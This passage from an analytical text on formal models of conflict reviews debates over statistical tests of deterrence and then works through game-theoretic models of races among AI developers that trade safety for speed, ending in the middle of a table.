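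Formal theorists could make the same complaint about their opponents. In *The Modeling Enterprise and Security Studies*, Powell (1999) described the frustration of seeing scholars "explain" almost any outcome after the fact to fit existing theories of international relations, by which he meant theories written in ordinary language. He argued that a model works like an accounting standard because it lets outsiders check which conclusions follow from which assumptions.

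### Walt's three standards

Powell was replying to the political scientist Stephen Walt. In *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?* (1999), Walt proposed judging theories by whether they are logically consistent and precise, original, and supported by evidence. He thought recent formal work on international security did well on consistency but had produced few new ideas and little testing.

On originality, Walt complained that elaborate mathematics often led to familiar conclusions. Marc Kilgour and Frank Zagare had built a three-stage model of deterrence with uncertainty on both sides. They found, among other results, that deterrence is more stable when the players value the status quo more and when mutual punishment would hurt them more. Both points already follow from the simple threshold (G − S)/(G + C), which falls as S or C rises.

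A logically consistent model doesn't always make a definite prediction. Walt describes a deterrence model by Harrison Wagner in which a strong defender always retaliates against a first challenge, which makes the challenger less likely to try again. Barry O'Neill found a second equilibrium in the same model, in which no defender retaliates at first and the challenger always returns, so logic alone can't determine which outcome to expect.

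Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow (1999), in *Sorting Through the Wealth of Notions*, replied that consistency has to come first. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a theory that contains one fits all possible evidence and nobody can test it. Zagare finds such a contradiction in classical deterrence theory. In the game of chicken, mutual restraint isn't an equilibrium, because each player does better by attacking a restrained rival. To explain peace, theorists had to treat states as rational when a threat holds them back and as irrational when they threaten mutual destruction. Zagare (2023) adds that analysts can then draw whichever conclusion suits their policy preferences.

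Walt had pointed out that flawed theories can still be great achievements, citing Darwin, who couldn't explain how parents pass on favourable traits. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow answered that many of Walt's examples were incomplete or vague rather than contradictory. Theorists can fill in a gap later. This seems right, and it also protects much of the case-study literature, whose generalisations are more often incomplete than contradictory.

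The modellers had a good answer on originality too. Working through a familiar argument formally can expose an assumption that nobody had noticed. Schelling had argued that two nuclear powers might each strike first because each feared that the other was about to. Powell showed that this argument assumes that neither side can end the crisis by giving up what is at stake. If either side can, nuclear war can occur only by accident. Formal work also makes mistakes easier to find. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow report that a surprising equilibrium they had published with a colleague turned out to be a mathematical error, which they could simply correct. Orme's dispute with Lebow over the facts of past crises had no such resolution.

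Walt counted 89 articles with formal models in four journals between 1989 and 1998, of which 35 contained systematic evidence. He took this as a sign that testing was not central to the field, while Powell thought that a share of about 40% showed the opposite. The figure means little without a matching count for informal work, and Powell noted that two of the most influential informal works of the previous twenty-five years, by Kenneth Waltz and Jervis, had no systematic tests either. Niou and Ordeshook (1999) defended formal methods in *Return of the Luddites*, but agreed with Walt that modellers in security studies seldom start from a well-documented pattern that needs explaining.

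Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow's best evidence of success was a forecasting model that Bueno de Mesquita had developed and the US government used. Stanley Feder, a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) official, reported that it was accurate about 90% of the time, and every time it contradicted the analysts who had supplied its data. The analysts supplied that data before anyone knew the outcome, so the model avoids Green and Shapiro's charge. But it mostly forecast political bargaining of many kinds, so its record provides little evidence about whether nuclear threats work.

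The exchange changed few minds. Walt (1999), in *A Model Disagreement*, repeated that the recent models had not yielded powerful new insights, though he still valued formal theory's contributions. Powell acknowledged that both he and Walt had chosen examples to suit their arguments, the same fault Achen and Snidal had found in the historians.

### A checklist for formal models of conflict

These questions apply to any formal model of conflict, whether the players are states or companies.

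1. Do the conclusions follow from the stated assumptions, and can another researcher reproduce them?
2. Which assumption produces the main result, and does the result survive a reasonable change to it?
3. Did the modeller fix the players' values and beliefs without using the behaviour that the model is meant to explain?
4. What observable behaviour would contradict the model? If it has several equilibria, does anything in it indicate which one to expect?
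5. Do the real actors get enough practice, feedback or competitive pressure to behave as if they were calculating?
6. Do the tests include cases in which the conflict could have happened but didn't?
7. Does the model predict anything that a simpler explanation would miss?

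## Why did statistical tests of deterrence reach opposite results?

The political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected crises in which deterrent threats had worked as well as crises in which they had failed. *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (Huth and Russett 1984) examined 54 cases of extended immediate deterrence between 1900 and 1980, in which a challenger had threatened a state and a third party, the defender, tried to prevent the attack. Their revised list from 1988 has 58 crises from 1885 to 1983, and they judged that the defender's threat had succeeded in 34 of them, or 59%.

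Lebow and Stein's *Deterrence* (1990) reexamined largely the same crises. It accepted about ten as real attempts at deterrence and at most two as successes. Fearon pointed out that if Lebow and Stein were right, they had helped to find one of the strongest patterns in international politics, comparable to the near absence of war between democracies.

### Checking the counts

The figures of ten and 58 come from different sets of cases. Lebow and Stein began with the 1984 collection, which grew to 57 cases when they coded three complicated crises twice. They then added cases from the 1988 revision. They examined 67 cases in all, including only 51 of the final 58.

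Lebow and Stein first found eleven deterrence encounters, eight failures and three successes. They had counted the Munich crisis of 1938 as two encounters, and later merged these into a single failure, which left eight failures and two successes. Fearon gives the number of cases they discarded as 53, 43 and 41 in different places. The 43 are cases without convincing evidence that the challenger meant to attack or that the defender made a credible effort to deter it. The 53 may also include crises that Lebow and Stein rejected on other grounds.

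Their two successes were an American warning to Turkey not to invade Cyprus in 1964 and an Egyptian threat that held Israel back from attacking Syria in May 1967. Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, rejected the first because the United States had threatened to suspend economic aid rather than use force, and counted the second as a failure because Israel attacked Syria in June 1967. As a result, the two final lists have no successes in common.

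### Intentions or behaviour

Huth and Russett relied on states' visible behavior. They counted a crisis as a case if official statements or troop movements showed that the challenger's leaders were at least considering force, and if a defender answered with a threat of its own. They coded deterrence as a failure if the challenger then used force on more than a small scale, with a threshold of about 200 to 250 deaths, or if it won substantial concessions by threatening force.

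Lebow and Stein thought this evidence too weak, because governments move troops for many reasons. They wanted historical evidence, preferably documents, that the challenger seriously intended to attack and the defender seriously intended to resist. They coded every case themselves, had their students do the same independently, and met to resolve the differences. Many crises failed this test. They concluded, for example, that Germany never seriously considered attacking France over Morocco in 1911, and that Iraq's threat to Kuwait in 1961 was probably a bluff. Huth and Russett counted Kuwait as a success for Britain.

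Some of the disagreements were about facts. Lebow and Stein cited historians who treat the Soviet pressure on Turkey in 1946 as purely diplomatic, while Huth and Russett cited British intelligence reports of Soviet troop movements that March. But often researchers agreed on what had happened and classified it differently. When Syria stopped its attack on Jordan in 1970, Lebow and Stein called this compellence, which means using a threat to make an opponent do something or stop what it is already doing. Huth and Russett called it successful deterrence, because the fighting had stayed below their threshold. George and Smoke counted the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 as a failure of American deterrence because the blockade took place, while Huth and Russett counted it as a success because no armed attack followed.

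Lebow and Stein counted a crisis as a case of deterrence only if the defender had demonstrated its resolve beforehand. Huth and Russett made the strong objection that resolve is one of the factors that are supposed to make deterrence succeed, so a researcher who includes only resolute defenders can't find out whether it helps. They also complained that their critics had no explicit coding rules fixed without regard to the outcomes, and that the documents for many crises aren't available.

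But Huth and Russett couldn't avoid judging intentions either. They dropped some of their original cases after new evidence showed that the supposed attacker had never meant to attack. In their 1984 article they also admitted that nobody can know for certain why a challenger held back, though they were satisfied that the defender's threat was largely responsible in their cases.

Fearon argued that the theory itself couldn't settle the dispute, because its challenger chooses only between attacking and not attacking. Real challengers often want a concession and would rather get it without a war. At Munich, the prospect of war with Britain and France helped dissuade Hitler from attacking Czechoslovakia, but his own threats won him the Sudetenland, the part of the country he had demanded. To call this a success or a failure, a researcher has to decide how large a concession counts as failure,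 and the theory doesn't define a threshold. Danilovic (2001), in *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, later added compromise as an outcome between success and failure.

### How challengers select themselves

Even perfect coding rules would leave a larger problem, which comes from how crises begin. Fearon started from costly signals, acts that reveal resolve because a bluffer would lose too much by taking them. A leader who threatens a rival in public and then backs down looks weak to voters or to colleagues in a ruling party. Fearon calls this damage to the leader's standing an audience cost. A leader who is ready to fight doesn't expect to incur it, so the threat is less risky for him than for a bluffer.

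Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, works this out as a game with four steps. The challenger threatens or does nothing, the defender answers with a threat or gives way, the challenger attacks or backs down, and the defender fights or concedes. A simplified version shows who enters a crisis. Let G be the challenger's gain if the defender gives way, r the audience cost of backing down, and p the chance that the defender stands firm. The status quo again counts as zero. An opportunist would rather back down than fight, so it challenges only if

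(1 − p) × G − p × r > 0,

which is the same as p < G / (G + r). If G and r are both 10, an opportunist challenges when it thinks the chance of resistance is below one half. A determined state might value even a war at 2. It expects (1 − p) × 10 + p × 2 from a challenge, which is positive whatever p is, so it challenges in either case.

An ally's firm promise to defend a small state keeps opportunists away, so the few remaining challengers are mostly determined. The ally can work this out too. It has little reason to bluff against a rival that is likely to fight, so it probably means any threat it makes. But the challenger already took the risk of resistance into account before it began, so it learns little from the threat. The most credible crisis threats should therefore fail most often.

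This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the choices that produce the cases we observe also affect their outcomes. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 states want something that a defender protects. Eighty are opportunists and 20 are determined.

| | Weak commitment | Strong commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunists that challenge | 80 | 5 |
| Determined states that challenge | 20 | 20 |
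| Challengers that back down when threatened | 80 | 5 |
| Challengers that attack | 20 | 20 |
| Success rate of crisis threats | 80% | 20% |

The strong commitment cuts the number of challenges by three quarters, but a researcher who studies only crises would find that threats work far less often under it. (Attacks stay at 20 because the example assumes that nothing can deter the determined states. A strong enough commitment would presumably keep some of them out as well.)

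The example also reproduces the dispute over the data. The threat worked in 85 of the 125 crises in the two columns, or 68%. A researcher who discards the opportunists because they never seriously meant to fight is left with 40 crises, and the threat failed in all of them. Lebow and Stein had explained the low success rate by motivated bias, but Fearon showed that rational challengers could produce the same rate. *Practicing Coercion* reaches a similar conclusion by another method. It finds that Lebow and Stein's data support deterrence theory more strongly than the data of the theory's proponents do, if one reads the data as evidence about necessary and sufficient conditions.

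Within any one crisis, a more believable threat should still be more likely to work. Credible threats appear more likely to fail only when a researcher compares crises that began with different expectations.

### Serbia, Russia and Britain in July 1914

The outbreak of the First World War allows such a comparison within a single crisis. After the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to its throne, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum with German support. German and Austrian leaders were almost certain that Serbia would fight, thought Russia might, and considered British intervention less likely.

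Serbia mobilised almost at once. The signal was credible but changed nothing, because Austrian leaders had already expected Serbia to reject the ultimatum when they sent it.

The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had accepted the danger from Russia in advance. In early July he described three possible results to his assistant, Kurt Riezler: the war might stay local, spread to Russia and France, or draw in Britain as well. According to a historian's summary of Riezler's diary, Bethmann thought the first two about equally likely and the third less so, which puts the chance of Russian intervention at one half or more. When reports of Russian military preparations began reaching Berlin on 26 July, he soon concluded that Russia would probably fight, and in response he tried to make sure that Russia got the blame.

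German leaders were slower to believe Britain. On the night of 29 July they learned of Foreign Secretary Edward Grey's warning that Britain could not stand aside for long if France became involved. Bethmann cabled Vienna twice to urge restraint, but the effort was brief and Austrian leaders were already too committed to change course quickly. German leaders went on hoping for British neutrality until Britain declared war on 4 August. Even so, Fearon argues that the least credible of the three signals influenced German policy the most, as his theory implies.

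All three threats failed, so the case for Britain depends on what an earlier warning would have done, which nobody can observe. The three decisions were also connected, because whether Russia fought could depend on what Britain did. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has argued that Russia's partial mobilisation, rather than Grey's warning, changed Bethmann's mind. Fearon disagrees, but calls his results supportive rather than decisive.

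He adds a case in which a doubtful threat worked. When Germany used gunboats to collect debts from Venezuela in 1903, it had reason to expect no American resistance, because the US secretary of state had said his government wouldn't oppose force that didn't lead to a seizure of territory. President Theodore Roosevelt then assembled a large fleet in the Caribbean. Historians still argue over whether he really threatened war, but Germany agreed to arbitration. It had chosen this quarrel because it looked safe, and it had much less reason to fight over Venezuela than over the Balkans in 1914.

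### Testing the reversed prediction

Fearon tested his theory on the same 58 crises. He mainly distinguished between what a challenger could know before a crisis and what it learned during one. An alliance is visible beforehand, so it should discourage opportunists and be associated with failed threats in the crises that still occur. Measures the defender takes during a crisis give the challenger new information and should be associated with success. The second prediction fits Huth's earlier finding, in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, that a defender did better if it could deny the challenger a quick victory and bargained in a way that showed resolve without provoking the challenger.

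Military strength needs a different argument, because it also influences what challengers choose to dispute. A weak state is unlikely to threaten something a great power obviously cares about, but it may challenge a distant interest that the great power might abandon. If the great power then makes a serious threat, the weak state learns that it guessed wrong and backs down. Threats succeeded in 18 of the 20 crises in which a major power threatened a minor one, and in 16 of the other 38 (42%). (Fearon gives 34 crises and 47% for the second group, but those figures don't fit his total of 58 crises.) The usual explanation, that the weaker side backs down because it sees it would lose, would require small states to overlook a great power's superiority when they made their threats and notice it only afterwards.

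The figures for nuclear weapons are similar. After 1945, threats by nuclear-armed defenders worked in 12 of 15 crises, compared with 2 of 9 for other defenders. Fear of nuclear attack could have persuaded the challenger to give up in at most two of the successes. Only 1 of the 15 nuclear defenders shared a border with the state it was protecting, compared with 5 of the 9 others. Challengers seem to have picked disputes in which the nuclear power had less at stake.

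Threats also failed more often between states with a history of conflict. They failed in only 2 of 18 crises between states that had not faced each other in a crisis before, but in 22 of the other 40. (The article prints 18 instead of 22, but 18 is the number of successes; the figure of 22 follows from the total of 24 failures.) A state that has resisted once has shown that it cares, so a rival that challenges it again is likely to be determined. Huth had attributed the pattern to the defender's reputation for bullying or giving in, but Fearon found no reliable difference between the effects of the various bargaining styles.

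The evidence on alliances is weaker, though it bears most directly on the reversed prediction. Threats were less successful when the defender was allied with the state it was protecting or was close to it, as Fearon expected. But the simple correlations, −0.12 and −0.17, are small and could easily arise by chance in 58 cases. The alliance effect becomes statistically reliable only in a model with nine variables, which is many for so few crises. Huth and Russett had already noticed the alliance pattern in 1984, so Fearon wasn't predicting unseen data.

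The results for trade contradicted the theory. Defenders that traded heavily with a threatened state were more likely to fight for it, so opportunistic challengers should have stayed away. Deterrent threats should then have failed more often in the remaining crises, but they didn't. Fearon acknowledged that, unless the result was an accident, challengers had apparently overlooked useful information about the defender. A theory that assumes rational actors has trouble explaining such an error if it is systematic.

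### Using the game as the statistical model

Another weakness of the usual statistical methods is that they assume each factor, such as the defender's military strength, pushes the chance of war in only one direction. In a game, this needn't be true. A very weak defender gives way, so there is no war. A somewhat stronger defender may decide to fight while the challenger still thinks it can win, which makes war more likely. The challenger holds back only when the defender is stronger still.

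Signorino and Tarar, in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, dealt with this by turning the game itself into a statistical model. The challenger attacks or accepts the status quo, and if it attacks, the defender fights or gives way. Each side knows something about its own preferences that the rival and the researcher can't see, and the model treats this hidden part as random. If W is the observable value of war to the defender and K the value of giving way, the chance that the defender fights is

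Φ((W − K) / √2),

where Φ is the standard function that turns a number into a probability, with zero giving 50%. If war is worth one unit more to the defender than giving way, it fights with a probability of about 76%. The model then uses this probability to work out what the challenger can expect from an attack, and compares that with the status quo in the same way. A computer searches for the values that make the outcomes of the real crises most likely.

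Signorino and Tarar applied the model to the 58 crises, and the challenger had attacked in 24 of them. If a hypothetical defender has half the challenger's forces and few other advantages, it almost always gives way, and the probability of war is 2%. If it has three quarters of the challenger's forces and slightly better conditions otherwise, it will probably fight, but the challenger still attacks, and the probability of war is 96%. If the defender's side has a quarter more forces than the challenger, along with closer trade and military ties, the probability of war falls to 24%.

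The model matches the outcome in 54 of the 58 crises (93.1%) and the challenger's decision in 56 (96.5%). These figures are less impressive than they look because the model has 21 estimated coefficients, more than one for every three crises, and Signorino and Tarar measured its fit on the same crises they used to estimate it. A flexible enough model can match almost any small set of past events. Huth and Russett's simpler 1988 model was right in 84% of cases, and someone who always guessed that the threat would succeed would be right in 59%.

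Signorino and Tarar also ran a harder test by estimating the model without two clashes on the border of Manchukuo, Japan's puppet state in north-east China, and then predicting how each ended. In 1937 Soviet troops seized some river islands, Japan sent a force of equal strength, and the Soviets withdrew. A year later the Soviets occupied a hill on the border. Japan was by then fighting in China and committed only half as many troops as the Soviets, who stayed and fought. The model predicted both results correctly, but the test was small, with only two cases that Signorino and Tarar chose themselves.

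The model also had the selection problem. It begins after the challenger has made its threat, so it leaves out the choice to threaten, which Fearon had shown to be crucial. Alliances were again associated with attacks, and Signorino and Tarar suggested self-selection as the likely reason. They wanted to model the whole sequence from the first challenge onwards, but this would have required many more cases than anyone had collected.

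### Perfect deterrence theory

Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour changed the theory itself. Their perfect deterrence theory, published in 2000, requires players to meet the strict standard of rationality behind subgame perfection and lets them differ in how much they value the status quo. It also separates a threat's credibility from its capability, which earlier theorists had tended to conflate. A threat is credible if the state making it would rather carry it out than give way, and capable if carrying it out would leave the other side worse off than under the status quo.

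Zagare illustrates the difference with a short game. A challenger either makes a demand or leaves things alone. The defender can concede to a demand or resist it. If the defender resists, the challenger either backs down or holds firm, which means war. Each player decides what to do by reasoning backwards from the last move.

| How the challenger ranks war | What the defender prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|
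| Below backing down | Conceding to war | No demand |
| Above backing down, below the status quo | Conceding to war | Demand, and the defender concedes |
| Above the status quo | War to conceding | Demand, then war |

In the first row, deterrence works even though the defender is unwilling to fight. The defender knows that the challenger would back down and can therefore safely resist, so the challenger never makes the demand. In the second row, the challenger is now willing to fight, and the defender gives in. In the third, the defender's threat is fully credible but fails because the challenger prefers war to the status quo, as Stein said Egypt did in 1973.

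Under the theory's definitions, a capable threat is necessary but not sufficient for deterrence, and a credible threat is neither necessary nor sufficient. Making war more terrible helps only up to a point. Beyond that, it can weaken a promise to protect an ally, because the defender would suffer too, which makes the promise harder to believe. Zagare therefore favours a nuclear arsenal just large enough to deter, whereas many earlier theorists supported larger ones.

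The theory has also been tested on data that aren't limited to crises. Stephen Quackenbush (2011) built a data set for studying general deterrence, estimated how each state valued the possible outcomes, and checked the theory's predictions of whether challenges would occur. Zagare reports that the results generally supported the theory. Another study of 2,536 settlements of conflicts between 1816 and 1992 found, as the theory implies, that settlements imposed by one side lasted longer than negotiated ones. Both studies are better evidence about general deterrence than any count of crises. But researchers can measure what states want only indirectly, and Zagare, who reports these successes, is one of the theory's inventors.

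Like the Wagner model that Walt described, the theory often has more than one equilibrium. When the players are unsure of each other's preferences, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody challenges the status quo. Usually there are others under the same conditions, and some can end in war. Zagare takes this to mean that peace through deterrence is fragile.

### Bias or self-selection?

These disputes did not refute the original theory's central claim, that a challenger is less likely to attack the more it expects resistance. It was a mistake to expect a comparison of crises to show this directly, because challengers differ in how much they want to fight.

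Fearon's argument doesn't refute the psychologists. A determined challenger that ignores a credible threat may be biased, or it may have weighed the risk and accepted it, and both accounts predict a low success rate. They differ over what the challenger believed beforehand. A leader with a motivated bias persuades himself that the defender will yield, as Lebow thought Nehru had done over the Chinese border. A leader who rationally enters a crisis goes ahead although he thinks resistance is likely, which is closer to what Bethmann told Riezler about Russia. To tell the two apart, researchers need evidence of what leaders expected before they acted, not just a record of threats and outcomes. Most of that evidence has to come from the kind of historical research that Achen and Snidal considered poor at testing theories.

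## How does a model of an AI race to the bottom work?

Disputes about deterrence often depend on what leaders believed before they acted. An AI race model has to specify at the outset what the developers believe, want and can do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) specifies all three, and a journal published the model in 2016.

The model has n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The team also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

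Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ = 2, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving up half the range of capability. If µ = 20, it helps only as much as moving up a twentieth of the range.

A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how bad a team finds a rival's success, and it is the same for all teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

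### Why teams cut corners

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The teams all face the same choice, so we can look for a Nash equilibrium in which they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n.

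To find it, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon). Its score rises by ε, so it now beats a rival that would have finished just ahead of it. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many teams there are. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's victory is worth s × (1 − e), so winning instead of the rival is worth the difference, s × e. The expected gain is therefore

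ε × s × e / µ.

The team also had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is

ε / n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

s = µ / (en).

If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

With five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the equilibrium safety level is 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 0.6. If all five teams began with complete safety, a team that lowered its safety by a small amount ε would gain ε/2 and lose only ε/5. As safety falls, winning becomes worth less because the AI is more likely to fail. At s = 0.4, the gain has also fallen to ε/5, so no team benefits from lowering its safety further. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach this point gradually, each lowering its safety a little in response to the others.

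All five teams end up worse off in equilibrium than under complete safety. Under complete safety, each has a one-in-five chance of a prize worth 1, for an expected value of 0.2. In equilibrium, the prize survives only 40% of the time, so each team's expected value is 0.08.

With two teams and the same µ and e, the formula gives s = 1 and no risk of disaster. Each team already has an even chance of winning, so it has more to lose by being careless.

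### What happens when teams know more

Now let each team learn its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. The equilibrium safety level becomes

s(x) = x / (en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, this is x/2. A team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of only 0.25, because it would rarely win anyway and so has little to lose. A team with a capability of 1.8 chooses 0.9.

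The more capable team still wins, since its score is also x/2, and the risk of disaster is high only when both teams are weak. When µ = 2, the more capable team has an average capability of 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the probability of disaster is 1/3.

If all capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. When the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can win only by lowering its own safety level to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The runner-up therefore has no reason to undercut the leader if s is at most Δ/e. The leader chooses that level, or complete safety if its lead is at least e.

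With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes a 70% risk of disaster. When µ = 2, two teams are less than one point apart in three quarters of races, and the average probability of disaster is 5/12. These are the results for both team sizes, with µ = 2 and e = 1:

| Probability of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 0.60 |
| Private information | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Public information | 0.42 | 0.67 |

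### What changes the risk

Nobody can measure µ or e for real developers, so the model is more useful for showing how the risk changes with them than for estimating the probability of disaster. Raising µ or lowering enmity reduces the risk whatever the teams know. For five teams with no information, either halving e to 0.5 or doubling µ to 4 cuts the probability of disaster from 0.6 to 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues thought that technology largely determines µ, though researchers might favour approaches where taking risks brings little advantage. They thought enmity seemed easier to change, for instance through joint projects or shared discoveries.

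More teams generally mean more danger, so Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge. The exception is private information when capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks there, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that a weak one wins. If µ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 1.3% to 0.5%. If the same teams know one another's capabilities, it rises from about 10% to 22%. (With e = 1, five teams are safer than two under private information only if µ is above about 7.3.)

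The most surprising result is that the race is never safer when teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, than when they know none. Whether public information is more dangerous than private depends on µ and enmity (e). At full enmity, public information is never safer than private, but with two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 0.67 under public information and 0.78 under private. Armstrong and colleagues note that teams could keep their progress secret where openness is dangerous, but that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

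### Six assumptions behind the results

Armstrong and colleagues assume the following conditions. Their method is simple enough that we can often change one condition and work out the new equilibrium.

- One winner. The highest score wins for certain, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck through a number m, called decisiveness. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning. In one of their examples, with high enmity, public information is riskier than private only when m is above 6, so the warning against openness fails in races where luck matters more. The warning about extra teams can fail if several AIs compete after they are built. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two competitors can then be more reckless than a larger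 number, provided they value winning much less than avoiding catastrophe.

- One choice of safety. Teams can't slow down when they see a warning sign or when a rival slows down. If they could, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can, pacing might be an equilibrium and safety would not have to settle at µ/(en).

- Safety always costs speed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adopts the same assumption on the grounds that meeting higher technical standards is expensive and slows development. If complete safety costs k points instead of one, the equilibrium without information becomes s = µ/(ken). In the example with five teams, they all choose complete safety once k falls to 0.4. If precautions made an AI easier to build, no team would gain by dropping them, and there would be no race to the bottom.

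- Correct beliefs. The teams know how many rivals they have, how hostile those rivals are and how much risk each shortcut adds. Suppose two teams with no information, µ = 2 and e = 1, each wrongly believe they face four rivals. They choose s = 0.4 in a race that would otherwise be completely safe. Optimism about the technology can do even more damage. If both teams count their rivals correctly but think disaster half as likely as it is, the equilibrium becomes s = µ/(en) − 1, which is zero here, and disaster is certain. More rivals and more enmity still make this race more dangerous, so those comparative statics survive, but the conclusion that these two teams are safe does not.

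- Identical enmity. If two teams with no information have µ = 1 and e = 0.5, both choose complete safety. If one team's enmity rises to 1, it lowers its safety to about 0.68. The other team lowers its own to about 0.78, though it is no more hostile than before, and the probability of disaster is about 28%. Reassuring one side may therefore not be enough, and the average level of enmity doesn't determine the risk. In Polborn's model, too, the player that most values winning determines how reckless everyone is.

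- Disaster depends on the winner alone. Under public information with e = 1, the runner-up takes no precautions at all, which does no harm only because it loses. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too and find that the race becomes more dangerous. With two teams, no information, µ = 2 and e = 1, giving both teams' precautions equal weight lowers the equilibrium safety level from 1 to 0.5. Each team now controls only half of the risk to its own success, and has no reason to protect a rival's. The case in which extra teams reduce the risk would probably fail as well, because it relies on weak, reckless teams doing no harm when they lose.

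Armstrong and colleagues mention several of these simplifications, including equal enmity and the lack of any process over time, but argue that the simple model still provides useful insights. Their argument is fair for the basic incentive to cut corners, which requires only that safety precautions slow teams down and that teams care who wins. It is less convincing for the effect of information, which depends on how decisive the race is.

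### Splitting an industry among more firms

Adding a team to the 2013 model adds a competitor with its own capability. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, ask what happens when more firms share the same total resources. (This is Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, not Bruce, whose forecasting model the US government used.)

Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms split a fixed pool of resources, each puts a larger share into speed. To use invented numbers, a single firm with 100 units might put 40 into speed and 60 into safety. Five firms with 20 units each might put 12 into speed and 8 into safety, so the industry spends 60 on speed and 40 on safety. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is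 more likely to cause a catastrophe.

*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago article about the paper, says the model assumes that unsafe AGI could be catastrophic and that firms believe being first is enormously valuable. Scarcity also matters, because a firm with plenty of resources for both speed and safety wouldn't have to take any from safety.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms. With fewer firms than this, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI, but with more, firms race even though the expected value of achieving it is negative. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the losers, and has a 0.3 chance of causing a catastrophe that means a loss of 40 for every firm. The expected value of achieving it is (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 40) = 7 − 12 = −5, so each firm would prefer that nobody did.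 But a firm that stays out while a rival achieves AGI at the same risk expects −12. With five equally matched firms, competing is worth 7/5 − 12 = −10.6, which is still better than staying out. The shared loss cancels out, as it did in the simple calculation, so the danger gives no single firm a reason to leave. Armstrong and colleagues couldn't ask whether teams would prefer that nobody built AI, because in their model somebody always does.

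According to the University of Chicago article, this helps explain why some company leaders warn of catastrophe while investing billions in AI. But leaders who believe their own company is safer than its rivals could behave the same way, so this behaviour doesn't show that firms see negative value in the race.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above the critical number of firms it makes AGI more dangerous. Restricting access to computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

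A firm can also make the race safer by committing to develop AI more slowly and safely, because its rivals should respond by slowing down too. All of them may end up better off, so a firm may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest. A cautious government project could have a similar effect on private developers. But this commitment works only if rivals believe it, and the firm may be tempted to speed up again once they have slowed down.

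## Do AI race models agree with one another?

If a modeller can get any result from formal theory, AI race models should contradict one another, and some of them do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that a worse shared catastrophe does nothing to slow a race, whereas *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* concludes that a bad enough catastrophe gives each country a selfish reason to stop. Both models have two rational players, a prize for the winner and a disaster that harms everyone. The contradiction is less damaging if it comes from an assumption that somebody could check.

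A single model can also predict more than one outcome. O'Neill, for example, found a second equilibrium in a deterrence model. Fudenberg and Koh's model of two AI firms can also have more than one equilibrium, but they worked out when this happens.

### When firms can either race or pace

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each unit of capability a firm gains raises its profits by α (alpha), and each unit its rival gains lowers them by β (beta). They assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. At full speed, capability rises by one unit per unit of time, while the safety threshold rises by g, a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant λ (lambda) when the leading firm is above the threshold and zero otherwise.

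Suppose both firms are exactly on the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace, they advance only as fast as the threshold, and their profits grow at g × (α − β). Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth, but it exposes both firms to the hazard λ. Both prefer pacing when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

Below this cutoff, pacing can't last because either firm could race alone, face the same hazard as if both raced, and earn at least as much.

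Now suppose that one firm leads and its rival will race whatever happens. The leader could slow to the speed of the threshold until the rival catches up. This avoids the hazard for a while but costs the leader (1 − g) × α in profit growth. The rival's speed is the same either way, so β drops out. Racing remains the leader's best choice as long as

λ ≤ (1 − g) × α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

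| Hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
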